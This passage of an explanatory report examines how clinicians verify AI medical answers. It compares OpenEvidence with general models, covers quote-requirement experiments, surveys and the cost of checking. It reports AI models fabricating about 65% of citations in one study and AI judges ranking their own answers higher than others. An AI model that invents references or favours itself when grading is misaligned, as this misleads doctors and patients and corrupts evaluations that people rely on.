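An older test called SourceCheckup, published by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, measured how often medical references support the statements they accompany. The team used a language model to split answers into statements and compare each with the cited sources. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Those models are now out of date, and the rates are weak evidence about OpenEvidence,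 but *Verifiable by Construction* still found this problem in Claude Opus 5's quotes from medical guidelines.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached different conclusions about which was better. In the first, published in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that three general models did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence.

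| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100, from an institution's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded them | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Public test questions | 500, graded by three AI models | 187, graded by doctors |
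| Disputed or declared interests | OpenEvidence alleges that the authors were building a competing product | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors |

OpenEvidence says that Oermann's group asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The company called for a retraction. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. UpToDate objected that outsiders can't reproduce the results because the researchers published only a sample of their real questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in discrediting the study, but UpToDate's objection is fair.

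Feng and colleagues do not work for OpenEvidence, and the statistician did not know which system was which during the analysis. The company still had a large role in the study. It helped plan the data collection and emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed the survey. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Both groups preferred OpenEvidence, but account holders did so more strongly.

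In each study, the kind of tool that had supplied the real questions did better. Doctors may bring different questions to ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, and each tool may suit its own users. This could explain only part of the difference, because the results also differed on questions from HealthBench, a public test used in both studies. The AI graders put the general models ahead, while the doctors preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy by 14 percentage points.

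Some of that difference plausibly comes from the AI graders. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer Feng and colleagues' 620 questions and then rank all the answers with authorship hidden. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. A panel that includes the models being tested therefore disadvantages any tool that has no judge on it.

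The comparisons are less informative about checking. Feng and colleagues asked doctors which answer was "easier to verify", and OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 26 points. But the doctors in this main analysis saw no citations. They took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five criteria, and their agreement about verifiability was little better than chance. In a second group that saw citations, OpenEvidence's lead was 60 points. Doctors evidently liked how its references looked, but two minutes is too short to check whether the references supported the text.

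The tools have also changed since then. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence released three new models in September and that another, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA. MedQA consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so a perfect score is no evidence that the model cites well.

### Requiring a quote for every label

Asking a model for an exact quote should make its answer easier to check, but may also change the answer. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Three models labelled each trial by whether it accepted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (which has spread), both or neither. They could also answer "unclear", which counted as abstention. In one condition they gave only a label, and in the other they added a supporting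 quote. The researchers ran each condition three times.

| Model | Abstained, label only | Abstained, with quote | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, with quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 15.7% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 2.2% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 78.5% | 72.5% |

All three models abstained about two percentage points more often when they had to quote. Accuracy fell by six points for Claude, which is probably a real drop, and slightly for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which could be chance. These accuracy figures appear to count abstentions as errors, so GPT-5.2 and Claude tie at 78.5% in the first condition even though Claude gave roughly twice as many wrong labels. Someone screening trials would much rather get GPT-5.2's "unclear" answers than Claude's wrong labels.

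A program then searched the abstract for each quote. It found an exact match in 83% to 91% of runs, and in most of the other runs, the model gave no quote. When the models did quote, 97% to 99% of the quotes were exact.

Support was much weaker. The same three models judged each quote, given only the quote and its label. They accepted 74% to 79% of GPT-5.2's quotes, 67% to 74% of Claude's and 48% to 59% of Gemini's, depending on the judge. Gemini's quotes were accepted least often even though it was the most accurate model. One likely reason is that a short quote can show that patients with localised cancer were eligible, but seldom that everyone else was excluded.

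Discarding inexact quotes hardly changed how well the remaining labels matched the truth. Discarding quotes that a judge rejected raised Claude's F1 score, which balances wrong labels against missed ones, from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92. Gemini's score stayed at about 0.94, even though the judges rejected around half of its quotes. A reviewer who rechecked all the rejected Gemini quotes would spend a lot of time confirming labels that were already right.

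Some errors can pass both checks. In seven trials, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, while the full paper showed that patients with localised disease could also join. A model could label such a trial "metastatic", give an exact quote that supports the label, and still be wrong. Most of the models' remaining errors were of this type, with trials open to both groups labelled as metastatic only. The reviewer has to open the full paper to catch them.

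### How clinicians say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital. Fifty-six used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for referral letters and discharge summaries. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line. Thirty-six of them (64%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose or an invented finding.

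At that rate, someone who drafts 20 letters a week would send six without a full check. The real number may be higher, since people in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues overstated how often they had searched. Users who trusted the tools more also checked less, although the link was moderate. Checking less might be reasonable if they had simpler documents or better tools, but the survey didn't measure either.

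Checking a medical claim is different from checking a discharge summary, for which the clinician has the patient's record and often remembers the case. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainees in general practice in Germany. Nearly all used AI at least several times a week, and most had seen it make things up. The trainees most often compared its answers with guidelines and established reference works. Many also relied on their own expertise to spot errors, and some checked the sources that the model gave or questioned it further.

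*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports similar habits among 15 family doctors in the US and the Netherlands, interviewed in the first half of 2025. They reread the answer, used their "gut" and asked follow-up questions, and some looked at the sources. One Dutch doctor chose the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources, and became suspicious of answers that cited a site he considered unreliable.

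These interviews show which methods doctors use, but not how often they use each one. Questioning the model again is probably the weakest method, since a model that misread a study the first time may repeat the mistake.

### When references don't affect the doctor's opinion

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) provides some evidence that doctors can overlook very bad references. Five doctors at an Israeli hospital submitted 50 dilemmas from their practice and rated the answers from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence. In half of the cases they also received an answer that a person had researched by hand, and they didn't know which answer was which. Researchers separately checked whether the cited works existed.

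About 65% of GPT-o1's citations were fabricated, while none of OpenEvidence's were. Doctors were about equally satisfied with both, and their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently linked to citation quality. When they rated answers blind, they found human answers somewhat more reliable and clearer, but not significantly better overall.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that this may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, but their study can't establish that. The doctors did not use the answers to treat anyone, and most of the rating questions were about things like clarity, length and time saved. A doctor could be pleased with a clear answer and still look up its sources before acting on it. With only five doctors, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Several members of the team work for the study's sponsor, although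 a researcher who had no part in collecting the data analyzed it.

To test automation bias directly, researchers could give doctors some wrong answers with convincing references and record how many they follow. The interviews hint at what such a test might show. Three of the German trainees admitted they had been at risk of letting an AI answer strongly influence them, and seven thought general practitioners are especially exposed because they often have no colleague to ask.

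### Why plausibility fails where knowledge is thin

A doctor can judge in almost no time whether an answer sounds right, and this works when the answer conflicts with something the doctor knows. But one of the German trainees said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge."

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and doctors notice 80% of the errors in their own field but only 20% outside it. An answer in which a doctor notices no error then has about a 1% chance of being wrong in the doctor's own field and a 4% chance outside it, though it may sound equally convincing in both cases. Suppose also that an error costs $500, and that opening the source takes $5 of the doctor's time and catches 90% of the remaining errors. Opening it then prevents an average loss of $4.70 in the doctor's own field, slightly less than the time is worth, and $18 outside it.

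Doctors should therefore open sources most readily when they know least about the subject. In the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of questions to OpenEvidence, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asker's own field. Doctors ask about what they don't know, so their own knowledge, the easiest check on an answer, tends to be weakest on the questions they most need answered.

Several of the German trainees formed their own opinion first and then used AI to confirm or challenge it, which gave them something to compare the answer with. But the systematic review found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. If the doctor and the tool make the same mistake, their agreement makes the doctor more confident in it.

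Checking an answer against an independent source doesn't depend on the doctor's prior knowledge in the same way. One Dutch family doctor had a very sick patient and no idea what was wrong. With her consent, he described the case to a model, which suggested a rare disease. He could not have judged that suggestion from experience, so he looked the disease up in his guidebook and found that it fitted.

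### Checking a dose, a guideline and a synthesis

How much work a proper check takes depends on what kind of claim the answer makes.

| Claim | What the doctor opens | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A drug dose | The official drug information | Whether the dose suits this patient's weight, kidneys and other drugs |
| A guideline's recommendation | The current guideline | Whether it applies to this patient and in this country |
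| A synthesis of many studies | The studies, plus a search for any that the answer left out | How good the studies are, and how to weigh those that disagree |

Suppose a dose takes one minute to check, a guideline takes five, and a synthesis takes five minutes for each of its 33 references. If the doctor's time is worth $120 an hour, the checks cost $2, $10 and $330. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $44 for the dose, $220 for the guideline and $7,300 for the synthesis. A wrong dose can easily do more than $44 of harm, so looking up the dose is nearly always worthwhile.

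The doctor also has to know the patient to finish the check. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that OpenEvidence launched a version in December 2026 that works with any electronic health record. A tool that uses the record to adjust a dose may save the doctor some work, but the doctor then has to check that it read the right weight or test result.

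OpenEvidence tends to assume that the user works in the US, which makes guidelines harder to check elsewhere. In *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, searched for ten common conditions and gave their location each time. The paper rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers for US users matched management guidelines better. A Canadian or Kenyan doctor may therefore need a different guideline even when the reference is real and supports the claim.

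The figure of $7,300 for a synthesis is probably too low, because reading every reference won't reveal a study that the answer omitted. Most doctors also could never spend nearly three hours on one answer. A more realistic check is to open the three studies that matter most to the decision, which would take 15 minutes and cost $30. Even if this caught only half of the errors, it would be worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $1,200. But doctors can only do this if the answer makes clear which studies its conclusion depends on, which a list of 33 references doesn't do by itself.

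Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. That may well be sensible, but the second opinion is much harder to check than the dose, since no single document contains the correct diagnosis for a particular patient.
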